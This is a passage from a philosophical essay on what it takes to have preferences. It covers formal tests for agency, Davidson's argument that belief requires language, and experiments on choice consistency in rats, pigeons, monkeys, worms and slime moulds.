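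Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, applies Bayes's rule to everything, without first sorting agents from devices. He works with simple simulated worlds made of cells that change by fixed rules, and asks how likely it is that any given arrangement of cells, s, has a utility function u:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s).

P(s | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have picked s. This excludes some goals that things promote by accident. Entropy, which is roughly disorder, increases nearly everywhere, so a chooser who wanted more of it could have picked almost any object, and the probability of picking the stone in particular is low. The starting weight P(u) counts against the function in the trivial proof. If that function takes 20 more binary digits to describe than a rival, and each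 digit halves its weight, it starts about a million times less likely.

Oesterheld's method gives even the stone a utility function, but he expects objects like it to get mostly constant functions, which assign the same value to everything and so express no preferences. He accepts that the starting weights are ultimately subjective. His method also treats an object's goal as the goal somebody would have had in choosing it. A person who wanted to slice bread would choose a bread knife, so the method might assign the knife a preference for slicing bread, though this looks like the purpose of a tool rather than a preference of its own.

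### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The bread knife fails this test, because it would cut just as well if slicing bread began to spoil it. The paper's own example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that the method of Orseau and colleagues considers only what a system actually does, so it could wrongly classify the rock as an agent. They add that a shorter description offers no advantage when a system makes only one choice between two options.

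Kenton and colleagues also give the example of a mouse standing between two squares on icy ground. When it sets off towards one square, it gets there 75% of the time and slips to the other 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with a probability of 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that wants it should start going left. If the experimenter instead makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slips 75% of the time, it should set off left to end up on the right.

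An experimenter can make such changes one at a time, give the mouse enough trials to notice each one, and record how its behaviour changes. The results show which of its movements are decisions and what those decisions are for. The trivial utility function can't predict these results, because it contains only what the mouse has already done. But the experimenter has to know that the mouse has noticed each change, so the test still depends on knowing what the mouse believes.

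MacDermott and colleagues object that the method needs someone to label certain variables as mechanisms, the settings that govern how other things behave. Given the same facts, the method can identify an agent when those labels are included but find none when they are left out. They also prefer a measure of degree to a yes or no answer. They acknowledge that their own score covers only the conditions in which the system has been acting, and that deliberate changes might help separate real goals from ones that merely happened to fit its behaviour.

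### A thermostat, a bacterium and a rat

Under all of these tests, the trivial utility function isn't enough for preference, but the tests can give different results for real systems. The rat with its two levers can be compared with a thermostat, which turns a heater on when a room is cold and off when it is warm, and with a bacterium such as *E. coli*. The bacterium swims in straight runs, then tumbles to face a random new direction, and it tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising.

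| Test | Thermostat | Bacterium | Rat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | Borderline | A useful shorthand | Yes |
| Orseau and colleagues | Close to even odds | Probably a device | An agent, if it finds new routes to the same drink |
| MacDermott and colleagues | 0.69 per decision | 0.02 if 60% of its moves are towards food | 0.49 if it takes sugar water 95% of the time |
| Oesterheld | Probably "wants" a steady temperature | Reaching food, or perhaps reproducing | Food and drink, or perhaps reproducing |
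| Kenton and colleagues | Not by itself | Probably not by itself | Yes, if it learns what has changed |

Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues explain that it is a borderline case because "keep the room near this temperature" and "if the room is too cold, start heating" are about equally simple. They contrast it with the network that suggests moves in the Go-playing program AlphaGo. This network only reacts to the board, but its goal of winning at Go is much simpler to describe than its mechanism, which is an enormous list of numbers. A system can therefore qualify as an agent without planning ahead.

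The thermostat scores higher than the rat on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, because it never makes a mistake. The rat could get a higher total by pursuing sugar water through a long maze, since the scores of separate decisions add up. Even so, a high score for each decision shows only that the behaviour is reliable. The bacterium's low score may likewise reflect its random tumbling and be little evidence of how important food is to it.

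*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) treats bacteria and all other living organisms as agents, but its working definition is deliberately weak and allows an agent any goal. A biologist may reasonably use it to pick out things worth studying. But it can't help us decide whether a bacterium prefers having food to not having it, or only follows a rule that usually leads it to food.

Kenton and colleagues' test separates the thermostat from the rat most clearly. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder. If an experimenter swaps the drinks, the rat will normally learn to press the other lever. A bacterium would probably keep swimming towards a food chemical even if an experimenter paired it with a slow poison.

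Kenton and colleagues point out that the thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater, so the thermostat counts as an agent when taken together with the process that created it. By the same reasoning, a population of bacteria might count as an agent over many generations, since those that avoided the poisoned food would leave more descendants. But a ranking belongs to whoever or whatever does the evaluating. The designers seem to be the ones who prefer the steady temperature, and it is doubtful that natural selection prefers anything. The rat adapts through its own learning, which is a better reason to say that the ranking belongs to the rat.

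Kenton and colleagues argue that for most systems trained by trial and error, the training process is an agent but the trained model isn't, because the model's behaviour no longer adapts. By their definition, however, a trained model could count as an agent if it changed its choice of task when it learned that the two tasks now had different effects. An experimenter could check this by swapping the effects, telling the model and offering it the same choice again, without further training.

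## Does having preferences require language?

An experimenter can tell a trained model that two tasks now have different effects, but a rat has to find out for itself because it has no language. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), Donald Davidson argued that a creature without language has no beliefs, desires or intentions at all. If he is right, the rat pressing levers does not prefer sugar water in the sense that a person does, and language does make a difference, contrary to the structural claim.

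Davidson did not think that thinking is silent talking, or that every thought needs a sentence to express it. He held that a creature can have thoughts only if it can express many of them and interpret what others say. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs his main argument in three steps:

1. A creature with any propositional attitude (a state such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is the case) has beliefs.
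2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief has language.

The conclusion follows from the steps, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them.

### From one belief to language

Davidson supports the first step with a story from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this and barks up the oak. Malcolm would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson replies that a belief is about a tree only if the believer also has many general beliefs about trees, for example that they grow, need water and can burn, though no particular one of these is essential. Wanting the cat to be in the tree, or fearing that it is, requires the same background beliefs.

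Davidson accepts that we successfully explain what dogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. But someone who knew nothing about engineering might explain a heat-seeking missile by saying it wanted to destroy an aeroplane, and would be wrong, because the desire belonged to the people who built it. So a useful explanation can be false, but it doesn't follow that our explanation of the dog is false. Davidson grants that dogs behave much more like people than missiles do, and that we often have no better way to explain what dogs do.

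The second step depends on surprise. Suppose a man believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. For Davidson, he is surprised only if he recognises that what he believed was false, and that recognition is a belief about a belief. Losing the old belief isn't enough. Davidson claims that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises of this kind.

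For the third step, Davidson argues that having the concept of belief means grasping that a belief can be false, because the world is a certain way whatever one thinks. A creature could tell colours apart, learn and find more food without grasping this. Conversation provides that understanding, since two speakers can disagree only if they take themselves to be talking about the same world. Davidson compares this to triangulation. A man bolted to the ground can tell an object's direction but not its distance, because he can't move to take a second bearing. Two speakers responding to the same object provide the two bearings. For the argument to work, language must be the only way to get the idea of objective truth, but Davidson writes of this point, "I confess I do not know how to show this."

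### What the concept of belief requires

Roskies replies that the argument fails on any single interpretation of "the concept of belief". On a demanding interpretation, a creature has the concept only if it understands that someone else can represent the world wrongly. Most developmental psychologists think children begin to understand this at about four. But children of two and three say things like "I want the green monkey", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs and desires, so the second step is false. Some psychologists, using tests that rely less on speech, think infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If so, the third step is false instead.

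On a weaker interpretation, having the concept only means understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Davidson himself treats surprise as a sign of this understanding, and infants seem to show surprise. In a 1992 experiment, the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a doll on a small stage, hid it behind a screen and visibly added a second. The infants looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal only one doll than when it revealed two. Roskies concludes that surprise doesn't depend on language.

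Davidson could fairly answer that the infants were startled rather than surprised, because looking longer shows that they registered a mismatch but not that they thought "I was wrong". But this weakens the second step, because if surprise requires thinking that one was wrong, it is no longer obvious that every creature with beliefs can be surprised. Malcolm's dog might hear the cat in the maple and run to that tree. It would then have changed its mind about where the cat was, even if it had no belief about having been mistaken.

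Davidson's triangulation argument also has gaps. Roskies points out that two creatures can respond to an object together without speaking, and that a creature must already take its partner to be part of the outside world before the partner can help it form the idea of an outside world. In *Awareness of Belief* (2001), Butterfill argues that someone can appreciate that other people's beliefs differ from their own without understanding what makes a belief true or false. In *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, Montminy adds that Davidson's reasons show at most that a thinker must be able to triangulate, not that it has ever done so.

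Davidson discusses a case imagined by the philosopher Donald Weiss. Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet, hatches on Earth and grows up alone, without language. He heats a strange metal and tries to hammer it flat, but it won't give. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs. To keep his conclusion, Davidson has to deny that Arthur is surprised, and the only ground he offers is the third step of his argument, which he admits he cannot prove.

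### Preferring one sentence true

Davidson's work on interpretation also ties preference to language. Experimenters who use Ramsey's method normally describe the gambles in words and assume that the subject understands the words as they do. Davidson wanted to work out together what a person believes, wants and means. His evidence is which of two sentences the person would rather have true, which the interpreter records before knowing what either sentence means.

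He adapted the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In this theory, a statement that is true whatever happens, such as "it will rain or it won't", has a utility of 0, because its truth is no news to anyone. Its utility is also the average of the utilities of "it will rain" and "it won't", weighted by their probabilities. For any sentence s, therefore,

0 = P(s) × U(s) + (1 − P(s)) × U(not s),

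which gives

P(s) = 1 / (1 − U(s)/U(not s)).

If s has a utility of 3 and its negation −1, the probability of s is 1/4. The person would be very pleased to learn that s is true and only mildly disappointed to learn that it is false, so they can't have been expecting s.

It also follows that a sentence and its negation can't both be good news. Davidson used such patterns to show how an interpreter could identify a stranger's words for "not" and "and" from preferences alone. The interpreter could then match whole sentences to events. If the stranger becomes confident of a certain sentence whenever the coffee is ready, the sentence probably means that the coffee is ready.

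A rat has no sentences to rank, but Davidson put sentences into Jeffrey's theory to interpret speech. In Jeffrey's own version, the objects of preference are propositions. Roskies notes that philosophers have understood propositions as sets of possible worlds or as states of affairs, neither of which consists of words. An experimenter could teach a rat that one tone means plain water is coming, another means salt water, and a third means one or the other. If the rat prefers plain water, Jeffrey's theory implies that it should rank the third tone between the first two, as long as it considers both drinks possible. The theory does require a lot of structure, because an evaluator must also rank negations and combinations of options coherently. A rat may well fail to do this, but its choices can provide evidence either way.

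### Which description the dog has in mind

Even if a creature without words can have preferences, it may be unclear what they are about. The oak in Malcolm's example is also the oldest tree in sight, and it may be the tree the cat climbed last time. A person can believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree, and can explain the difference. Davidson finds it hard to make sense of asking which of these the dog believes. He argues that we can't avoid the question by saying only that the dog thinks, of this particular tree, that the cat went up it, because the dog would still need some way of picking out the tree.

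In his 1979 paper "Do Animals Have Beliefs?", Stephen Stich made a similar point about a dog that expects to find a bone. The dog knows nothing about skeletons, so saying it believes there is a bone in the yard seems to credit it with a concept it lacks, and other English phrases don't seem to describe what it expects much better.

The same problem arises for preferences, since a rat that chooses sugar water might want something sweet, something nourishing or the drink it had yesterday. Murphy, in *Donald Davidson*, gives the example of a male wasp that tries to mate with a hammer orchid, whose lip resembles a female wasp. Whether the wasp has made a mistake depends on whether it was trying to copulate or to have offspring. Murphy argues that the wasp doesn't distinguish between these aims, so it simply does what it does. A man in the same position could have either aim and could act in ways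 that showed which.

Those steps needn't involve speech, though. An experimenter can offer the rat saccharin, which is sweet but provides no energy, and a tasteless starch solution, which does provide energy. If the rat prefers saccharin to plain water and ignores the starch, "something sweet" describes its preference better than "something nourishing". Experiments can't distinguish between descriptions that apply to the same things in every situation the rat could meet, such as "water" and "H₂O", but a rat probably has no preference that depends on that distinction.

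Roskies also finds a fallacy in the argument from content. Even if thoughts and sentences both have definite content, it doesn't follow that thoughts need language, unless only language can have definite content. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs require an internal code structured like a language, but that a creature could have this code without being able to speak or understand anyone.

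### Finding content in behaviour

José Luis Bermúdez's *Thinking Without Words* (2003) explains in detail how behaviour can fix the content of desires and beliefs, starting from what makes an action succeed. The content of a desire is the outcome that would satisfy it and so end the behaviour, and the content of a belief is the condition under which the actions it leads to would satisfy the desire. Malcolm's dog wants to reach the cat, and pawing at the trunk makes sense as a way of reaching it only if the cat is up the tree. That is enough for an observer to attribute to the dog a belief about where the cat is. Nothing in the dog's behaviour depends on whether the tree is an oak, so the observer should leave "oak" out of the description of that belief.

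Bermúdez distinguishes kinds of rationality by how a creature selects an action. Some behaviour is rational only in that a fixed response generally serves the creature well, as when an animal freezes at a shadow. In other cases, a creature can choose between several actions, such as fighting and fleeing, and takes the more suitable one because it can see directly what each offers. A third kind, the closest to ordinary human choice, requires instrumental beliefs, which are beliefs about what an action will bring about. A rat may be rational in this way if it learns that the drinks from two levers have been swapped and changes levers to get sugar water.

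Bermúdez argues that a creature can examine a thought only if the thought is expressed in a form the creature can attend to, and that only sentences of a public language provide this form. Creatures without language therefore can't think about their own beliefs or ask whether their reasons are good. This is close to Davidson's third step, that having the concept of belief requires language. But Bermúdez rejects the second step, that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, because a dog can believe that the cat is in the tree without having any thoughts about belief.

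His method gives less detail than a human speaker could. In "Why We Can't Say What Animals Think" (2013), Jacob Beck (not the Beck who wrote about revealed preference) questions whether this should count against animal thought. He suggests that we most likely have difficulty because animals' thoughts have a different format from our sentences. A photograph of a crowded street has definite content, although no sentence captures exactly what it shows. Similarly, a rat might represent sweetness as a position on a continuous scale, which would be definite even though "fairly sweet" is only a rough translation. This reply depends on evidence about how animals represent things, but it shows that failing to find the right words needn't mean there was nothing definite to describe.

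### Ranking, judging and describing

The debate conflates three abilities: a creature's ability to rank options, its ability to judge that one is better, and an observer's ability to state the ranking in words. The strength of Davidson's argument differs greatly across the three.

The least demanding account treats preferences as states that rank available actions according to what an organism detects about its surroundings and itself. Spurrett gives this account in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*. When an animal detects that it is dehydrated, for example, actions that lead to water move up the ranking. Such a ranking is useful because actions differ in many ways, including the energy and time they take, the danger they involve, and the food or shelter they provide, and an animal has to trade these off somehow. Spurrett argues that preferences of this kind could have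 evolved before anything like belief.

His main evidence is a computer program that learns by trial and error without a model of its surroundings. The program estimates the reward from each action in each situation, then uses the difference between the estimate and the reward it gets to correct the estimate. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 0 for each of two levers, and after each press moves that lever's estimate halfway towards the reward. If the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever 0.6, three presses of each raise the left estimate to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the right to 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525. The program now ranks left above right, although it stores no description of what the levers do or why.

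Spurrett warns that such programs often get help that an animal doesn't. A program learning chess, for example, typically receives the exact position of every piece and never has to tell a bishop from a pawn by looking. Even so, the lever example makes it plausible that something can rank actions without beliefs, and therefore without the network of beliefs from which Davidson's argument begins. The program distinguishes the levers without having a belief about either. Davidson could accept all of this and deny only that the ranking is a propositional attitude.

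Judging that sugar water is better than plain water is more demanding, because a judgement can be mistaken. Hausman's account of preference as a total comparative evaluation requires this ability, and Davidson's argument is most relevant to it. If judging requires understanding that one's judgement might be false, and only speakers can understand that, then rats make no judgements. Neither condition is established. On Bermúdez's view, a rat that chooses a lever because of what it expects to get is comparing outcomes in a simple way, and only assessing that comparison requires words.

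The examples of the oak and the bone mainly concern the observer's ability to state a ranking. An experimenter can record that the rat ranks drink A above drink B without deciding whether "sweet" or "nourishing" describes what it likes about A. The choice of word still matters for prediction, because a rat that wants sweetness and a rat that wants energy will respond differently to saccharin, which is sweet but provides no energy.

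A trained model that writes fluent English, by contrast, can easily state a ranking but may not choose accordingly. Fluent sentences would not be enough by Davidson's standard either, because he requires speakers to understand that they share a world with the people they are talking to.

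## What do animals' choices show?

Experimenters have tested rats, pigeons, monkeys and worms for consistent choice, using the kind of test that economists designed for shoppers. None of these animals can talk, so consistent choices by one of them are evidence that a creature can have a ranking without language. Many animals pass, though some of the tests are easy. Animals also fail in systematic ways, some of which resemble our own.

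### Rats and pigeons on a budget

In the 1970s John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and their colleagues gave rats a daily allowance of lever presses to divide between two drinks, root beer and Tom Collins mix (a sweet lemon mixer). They set each drink's price by varying how much a press delivered. When they changed the prices, they also adjusted the allowance so that the rat could still get the combination it had been drinking.

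This adjustment turns a price change into a test of the weak axiom. Suppose each sip takes one press, and a rat with ten presses chooses six sips of root beer and four of the mix. The experimenter then doubles the price of root beer, halves the price of the mix and raises the allowance to 14 presses, the number now needed for the old combination. If the rat drank more root beer, it would have to give up so much of the mix that its new combination would have taken fewer than ten presses at the old prices. The rat passed up that combination when it had more than enough presses for it, so choosing it now would contradict the earlier choice. A consistent rat will therefore drink no more root beer than before. Kagel, Battalio and colleagues (1975), in *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals*, found that animals did consume less of the goods whose prices rose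 and more of those whose prices fell.

*Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior* (Kagel and Battalio, 1980) describes a similar test on four pigeons that worked for food. The experimenters halved the food earned per response and gave each bird half the food it had been earning without requiring any work for it. A bird could still get its old amount of food by working as hard as before. Working harder would have been inconsistent with its earlier choice, because the same effort would have earned more food at the old rate. All four birds passed, which would happen one time in sixteen if each were equally likely to pass or fail. Further tests at four rates of food per response gave the same result except at the highest rate, where either the birds' behaviour was unstable or their preferences were changing.

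The rats sometimes didn't return to their original consumption when the original prices were restored. One rat's consumption of root beer settled at a clearly different level. This is consistent with GARP, because both combinations of goods were within the rat's budget in both periods and it might have been indifferent between them. Kagel and Battalio suspect instead that the rat had formed a habit. If so, its ranking changed during the experiment, and an investigator who pooled all the data would be wrong to assume that a single ranking produced the choices.

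A more serious failure occurred when the goods were food and water. After sharp price changes, hungry and thirsty rats repeatedly left part of their allowance unspent and lost a lot of weight. They were willing to work for food, so they presumably still preferred eating to starving. But the result counts against the idea that a rat can find its best combination of goods at any prices an experimenter chooses.

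### Monkeys and juice

The evidence from monkeys is much more detailed. In *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility*, Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017) had two rhesus monkeys choose between two bundles on a touch screen. Each bundle contained two drinks, for example 0.7 ml of blackcurrant juice and 0.2 ml of grape juice, and the heights of two bars showed the amounts. The experimenters kept one bundle fixed and varied the amount of one drink in the other until the monkey chose each bundle half the time. Over several months they found 921 points at which this happened. A line through points that a monkey finds equally good is called an indifference curve.

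The curves show how much of one drink a monkey would give up for another. One monkey gave up about 0.2 ml of blackcurrant juice for 0.1 ml of grape juice, so it was not just choosing the most liquid. When the experimenters let the monkeys drink 100 to 175 ml of grape juice before a session, the monkeys gave up less blackcurrant juice for the same amount of grape juice.

The curves also predicted new choices. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues fitted curves to part of the data and then checked them against points they had left out. These points were on average only 0.02 ml from the prediction when they lay on a curve used in the fitting, and 0.04 ml when the whole curve was new. A utility function that only listed past choices could not have made these predictions.

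The monkeys' choices were also transitive. In 41 comparisons, the better bundle contained more of both drinks, so a monkey could have passed by looking only for higher bars. Six comparisons were harder because the better bundle contained less of one drink. In those six, the monkeys chose against the expected order on no more than 13% of trials on average. Their choices also satisfied the weak axiom when the experimenters changed the number of bundles on offer.

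The monkeys did not make the same choice every time, so the experiment supports a stable ranking with some randomness, as in a random utility model. It is good evidence of this for two highly trained animals choosing between drinks.

### What the worm's perfect score is worth

The worm *C. elegans*, which satisfied GARP with 302 neurons, took a very different test. Katzen and colleagues held each worm by its middle at the border between two streams of bacteria, one of which makes worms grow faster than the other. The worm swung its head between the streams while electrodes recorded each pump of its throat. The pumps served as money, because a pump used in one stream could not be used in the other. Halving the density of bacteria in a stream doubled their price, since the worm then needed twice as many pumps to swallow the same number.

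The experiment had seven budgets, each with its own pair of densities. Each worm faced only one budget, for 12 minutes, so that it would not get full. Katzen and colleagues therefore tested the average choices of groups of 6 to 28 worms. They found no violations, whether or not the worms had previously fed on both foods.

This was an easy test to pass. In simulations, a chooser that divided its pumps at random violated GARP on these seven budgets only 13% of the time. Using averages made the test even easier, because the averages of random choosers can satisfy GARP.

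Katzen and colleagues also predicted the worms' choices on a harder set of 11 budgets, which a random chooser passes only 6% of the time. The predicted choices passed in at least 98% of simulations, but no worm faced these budgets. The predictions came from curves fitted to the group averages. In these curves, the share of pumps spent on a food rises as the food gets relatively cheaper. With two foods, any such curve satisfies GARP, because a contradiction would require the worm to eat less of a food on the budget where it is cheaper.

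Even so, the worms favoured the better food when both streams were equally dense, and ate mainly the worse food when the better one was dilute enough. The experiment shows that worms respond sensibly to the quality and density of food, but it provides little evidence that any individual worm has a consistent ranking.

The mechanism also looks simple. The worms' throats pumped at about the same rate in both foods, and they ate more of one by keeping their heads in it longer. A pair of sensory neurons called AWC probably helps them do this. These neurons became active when the food changed from better to worse, and earlier work showed that activating them cuts a head swing short. A worm that shortens its swings into the worse food will spend more time in the better one.

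However, AWC activity did not track the utility of what the worm was eating or how strongly the worm preferred the better food. It was highest when the two streams were about equally dense, so density did not indicate which food was better. Katzen and colleagues suggest that AWC signals changes in food quality and that other neurons contribute to the choice.

It is also unclear what the worms were maximising, if anything. They were not maximising their intake of the better food or of food overall, since either would have meant staying in one stream. A simple calculation of growth rates also gives the wrong prediction. The worms may have been seeking variety or checking whether something better had appeared in the other stream. A worm may also be unable to stop its head from swinging, in which case its mixed diet is partly a result of how it moves rather than what it prefers.

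Katzen and colleagues mention an experiment in which male fruit flies chose between pairs of females from ten inbred strains, and their choices put all ten strains in a single order. If a coin toss decided each of the 45 pairs, the results would form such an order only about once in ten million tries. But they would also form one if females of some strains simply stimulated males more strongly than others and each male approached the stronger stimulus, so the experiment does not show that the flies weigh one quality against another.

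### When an extra option changes the choice

If an animal assigns each option a fixed value, adding a third option should not change how it chooses between the first two. For example, offering watermelons should not affect a preference for bananas over apples (Stevens, 2010). Experimenters test this by adding a decoy, an option that is clearly worse than one of the others.

In 2011 Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman tested the choices of the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single-celled organism with no brain. It feeds on oats and avoids light, which harms it. They first offered it a dark patch with less food and a lit patch with more, and it chose each about equally often. When they added a dark patch with even less food, it chose the original dark patch more than three times as often as the lit one. However, its preferences were transitive when it chose between two patches at a time.

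If the slime mould hardly ever took the decoy, its choices of the original dark patch must have risen from about half to about three quarters. A random utility model cannot produce this rise, even if it draws a new ranking for every choice. Any ranking that puts the dark patch first among three options also puts it first among two, so adding a third option in such a model can never make the dark patch a more frequent choice.

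Bees and birds show similar effects. In 2002 Sharoni Shafir, Tom Waite and Brian Smith offered honeybees artificial flowers that differed in how much nectar they held and how far a bee had to crawl to reach it. Adding a third flower changed how the bees chose between the other two. Melissa Bateson, Susan Healy and Andrew Hurly found similar results in wild hummingbirds, using flowers that differed in the volume and sweetness of their nectar.

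Some of these animals may have been hungrier in one condition than in the other, because an animal has to sample a decoy to learn about it, and sampling a poor option means eating less. Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik tested this on starlings in 2004. A decoy changed the birds' choices when it also changed how well fed they were, and the effect disappeared when the experimenters kept the birds equally well fed. In that case the preference depends on hunger and is not inconsistent. This explanation fits animals that feed many times in a session better than it fits a slime mould that makes a single choice.

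An extra option can also give the chooser information, as the offer of cocaine did for the woman invited to tea. A hummingbird might take a poor flower as a sign that the whole area is poor. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to teach the bird beforehand that the decoy's quality is unrelated to that of the other flowers.

If neither explanation works, the slime mould does not give each patch a value that is independent of the other patches. Latty and Beekman conclude that it values options by comparing them with each other. This counts against one model of preference, but I see no need to stop using the word "preference" for the slime mould for that reason alone, since decoys affect people's choices in much the same way.

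The decoy also affected a choice that was already close, between a patch with more food and a safer one. The slime mould may have ranked both patches above worse ones without having a settled ranking between the two.

### Monkeys and gambles

Monkeys fail a different kind of test, which involves risk. The independence axiom, a close relative of Savage's sure-thing principle, requires that mixing the same gamble into two options not change which one is preferred. In *Risky choice*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022) gave three monkeys 36 tests each of this axiom, with juice as the reward.

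In a test of this type, a monkey might first choose between 0.25 ml of juice for certain and a gamble with a 20% chance of 0.5 ml, a 60% chance of 0.25 ml and a 20% chance of nothing. The experimenters then replace a 60% chance of 0.25 ml with a 60% chance of nothing in both options, so the monkey now chooses between a 40% chance of 0.25 ml and a 20% chance of 0.5 ml. A monkey that took the gamble in the first choice should take the 20% chance of 0.5 ml in the second.

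The monkeys reversed their preference in only 8% of the tests, but in 46% they changed how often they chose one option over the other. Such a change doesn't always violate the axiom, because some tests also altered the difference in expected utility between the options. Among the tests that left this difference unchanged, the monkeys changed how often they chose one option over the other in 41%.

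Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues explained the pattern best with a model in which monkeys distort probabilities. If 0.5 ml has a utility of 1 and 0.25 ml a utility of u, the value of a gamble is

V = u × w(chance of at least 0.25 ml) + (1 − u) × w(chance of 0.5 ml),

where w turns each probability into the weight the monkey gives it. For one monkey, the fitted u was about 0.32, and w turned 20%, 40% and 80% into about 23%, 51% and 91%. The gamble in the first pair is then worth about 0.45 and the certain juice 0.32, a gap of 0.13. In the second pair the values are 0.23 and 0.16, a gap of 0.07. The monkey should still favour the riskier option, but less often than before. Without the distortion, the gap would be 0.07 both times.

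The monkeys' violation of independence counts against expected utility theory, but they still rank gambles. The model that best fits their choices assigns every gamble a value. Monkeys also satisfy the continuity axiom, according to *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*. Under this axiom, if an animal ranks three rewards, some gamble between the best and the worst will be exactly as good to it as the middle one. Allais showed that people violate independence too. Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023) found in *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* that the two species made comparable risky choices.

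### Neurons that follow the ranking

A functionalist would want to know whether anything inside the monkey plays the role of a preference. In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019) looked for it in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that responds to rewards. They recorded 694 neurons while monkeys chose between bundles of juice, and 441 of them changed their activity during the task.

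The experimenters looked for and found neurons that responded equally to all bundles on an indifference curve and steadily more, or steadily less, to bundles on higher curves. One neuron responded about equally to two bundles, although the second had 0.15 ml more of a grape drink and 0.3 ml less of a blackcurrant drink. It responded more strongly to a third bundle that the monkey preferred to both, although that bundle had less blackcurrant than one of them and less grape than the other. A neuron that tracked the amount of a single drink would not do this. Other neurons tracked the drinks separately, but their combined activity also followed the curves.

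Other signals also fit the monkeys' choices. In *Smarter than humans*, Stauffer, Lak and Pastor-Bernier report that dopamine signals follow the transitive order of monkeys' preferences, and that orbitofrontal signals stay consistent when experimenters remove an irrelevant option.

Recordings alone can't show that these neurons help to produce the choice. In 2020 Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues electrically stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys. When two juices were offered together, a weak current shifted the monkeys' choices towards the juice whose offers covered the wider range of values. A strong current could make their choices more erratic. The experiment is close to the functionalist's test, in which changing the suspected state changes the choices, and the results suggest that activity in this region influences what monkeys choose.

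### Choosing without values

The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that brains may not normally compute economic value, in the orbitofrontal cortex or anywhere else. They use "value" to mean a quantity on a common scale that the brain uses to compare options. One of their points, also made in the debate about representation theorems, is that an animal can choose as if it were maximising a value without calculating one.

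They also point out that many things vary with value. An animal that expects a better reward becomes more attentive and excited, and moves more vigorously. The indifference-curve experiment shows that some neurons do more than register the amount of one drink. But two bundles that a monkey likes equally may also excite it equally, so a neuron that tracked excitement could follow the same curves.

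Hayden and Niv suggest that animals may learn directly what to do. Suppose a program starts with an even chance of pressing either of two levers. The left lever always delivers a reward, and the right lever does so 60% of the time. After each rewarded press, the program moves its chance of pressing that lever a tenth of the way towards certainty, so a first rewarded press on the left raises the chance of pressing left from 50% to 55%. The program will usually end up pressing left almost every time, even though it stores only its chance of pressing left and has no estimate of what either lever is worth. By contrast, the program in Spurrett's example, which learns to rank two levers, stores an estimate of the reward from each.

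The two programs behave differently when the options change. Suppose the program that stores only chances learns to choose between left and right, and separately between right and a third lever. It has no basis for its first choice between left and the third lever. A program with an estimate for each lever can compare them immediately. The monkeys behaved more like the second program, since their choices between new bundles could be predicted from their earlier choices and shifted after they drank a lot of grape juice. But a more complicated program could learn a rule that turns bar heights and thirst directly into a chance of choosing each bundle. The behaviour therefore makes it plausible that the brain uses a common scale, but doesn't prove it.

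Even if Hayden and Niv are right, animals may still have preferences. A tendency to press left rather than right ranks two actions, and it can explain why the animal presses left. Their argument casts doubt on the claim that a monkey's brain contains the numbers in an economist's utility function, but neither behaviourists nor Guala need that claim. The argument matters more to functionalists who think a preference requires a separate internal variable for the value of each option.

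### Drives or a common scale

There is a related debate about why animals would have evolved preferences. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny argued that most animals can manage with simple drives such as hunger, thirst and fear. Predators and rivals may hide or mislead, so an animal can benefit from flexible ways of tracking the world around it. But an animal has no such conflict with its own body, so evolution can produce a clear signal that the body is short of water and link it directly to drinking. For Sterelny, preferences are worth having only when an animal has so many possible goals that a few built-in drives can't organise its behaviour.

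Spurrett replies in "The Descent of Preferences" (2021) that reliable signals don't settle what an animal should do next. An animal has one body and can't do everything at once, and the benefits and drawbacks of each action keep changing. He argues that an animal can allocate its efforts efficiently by representing the expected value of the available actions on a common scale.

Suppose an animal's hunger has a strength of 7 and its thirst a strength of 6. If the strongest drive always wins, the animal looks for food. But suppose the food is across open ground, where effort and danger subtract 5 from the value of eating, and there is water nearby, where they subtract only 1 from the value of drinking. An animal that weighs all of these on a common scale would value eating at 2 and drinking at 5, so it would drink first.

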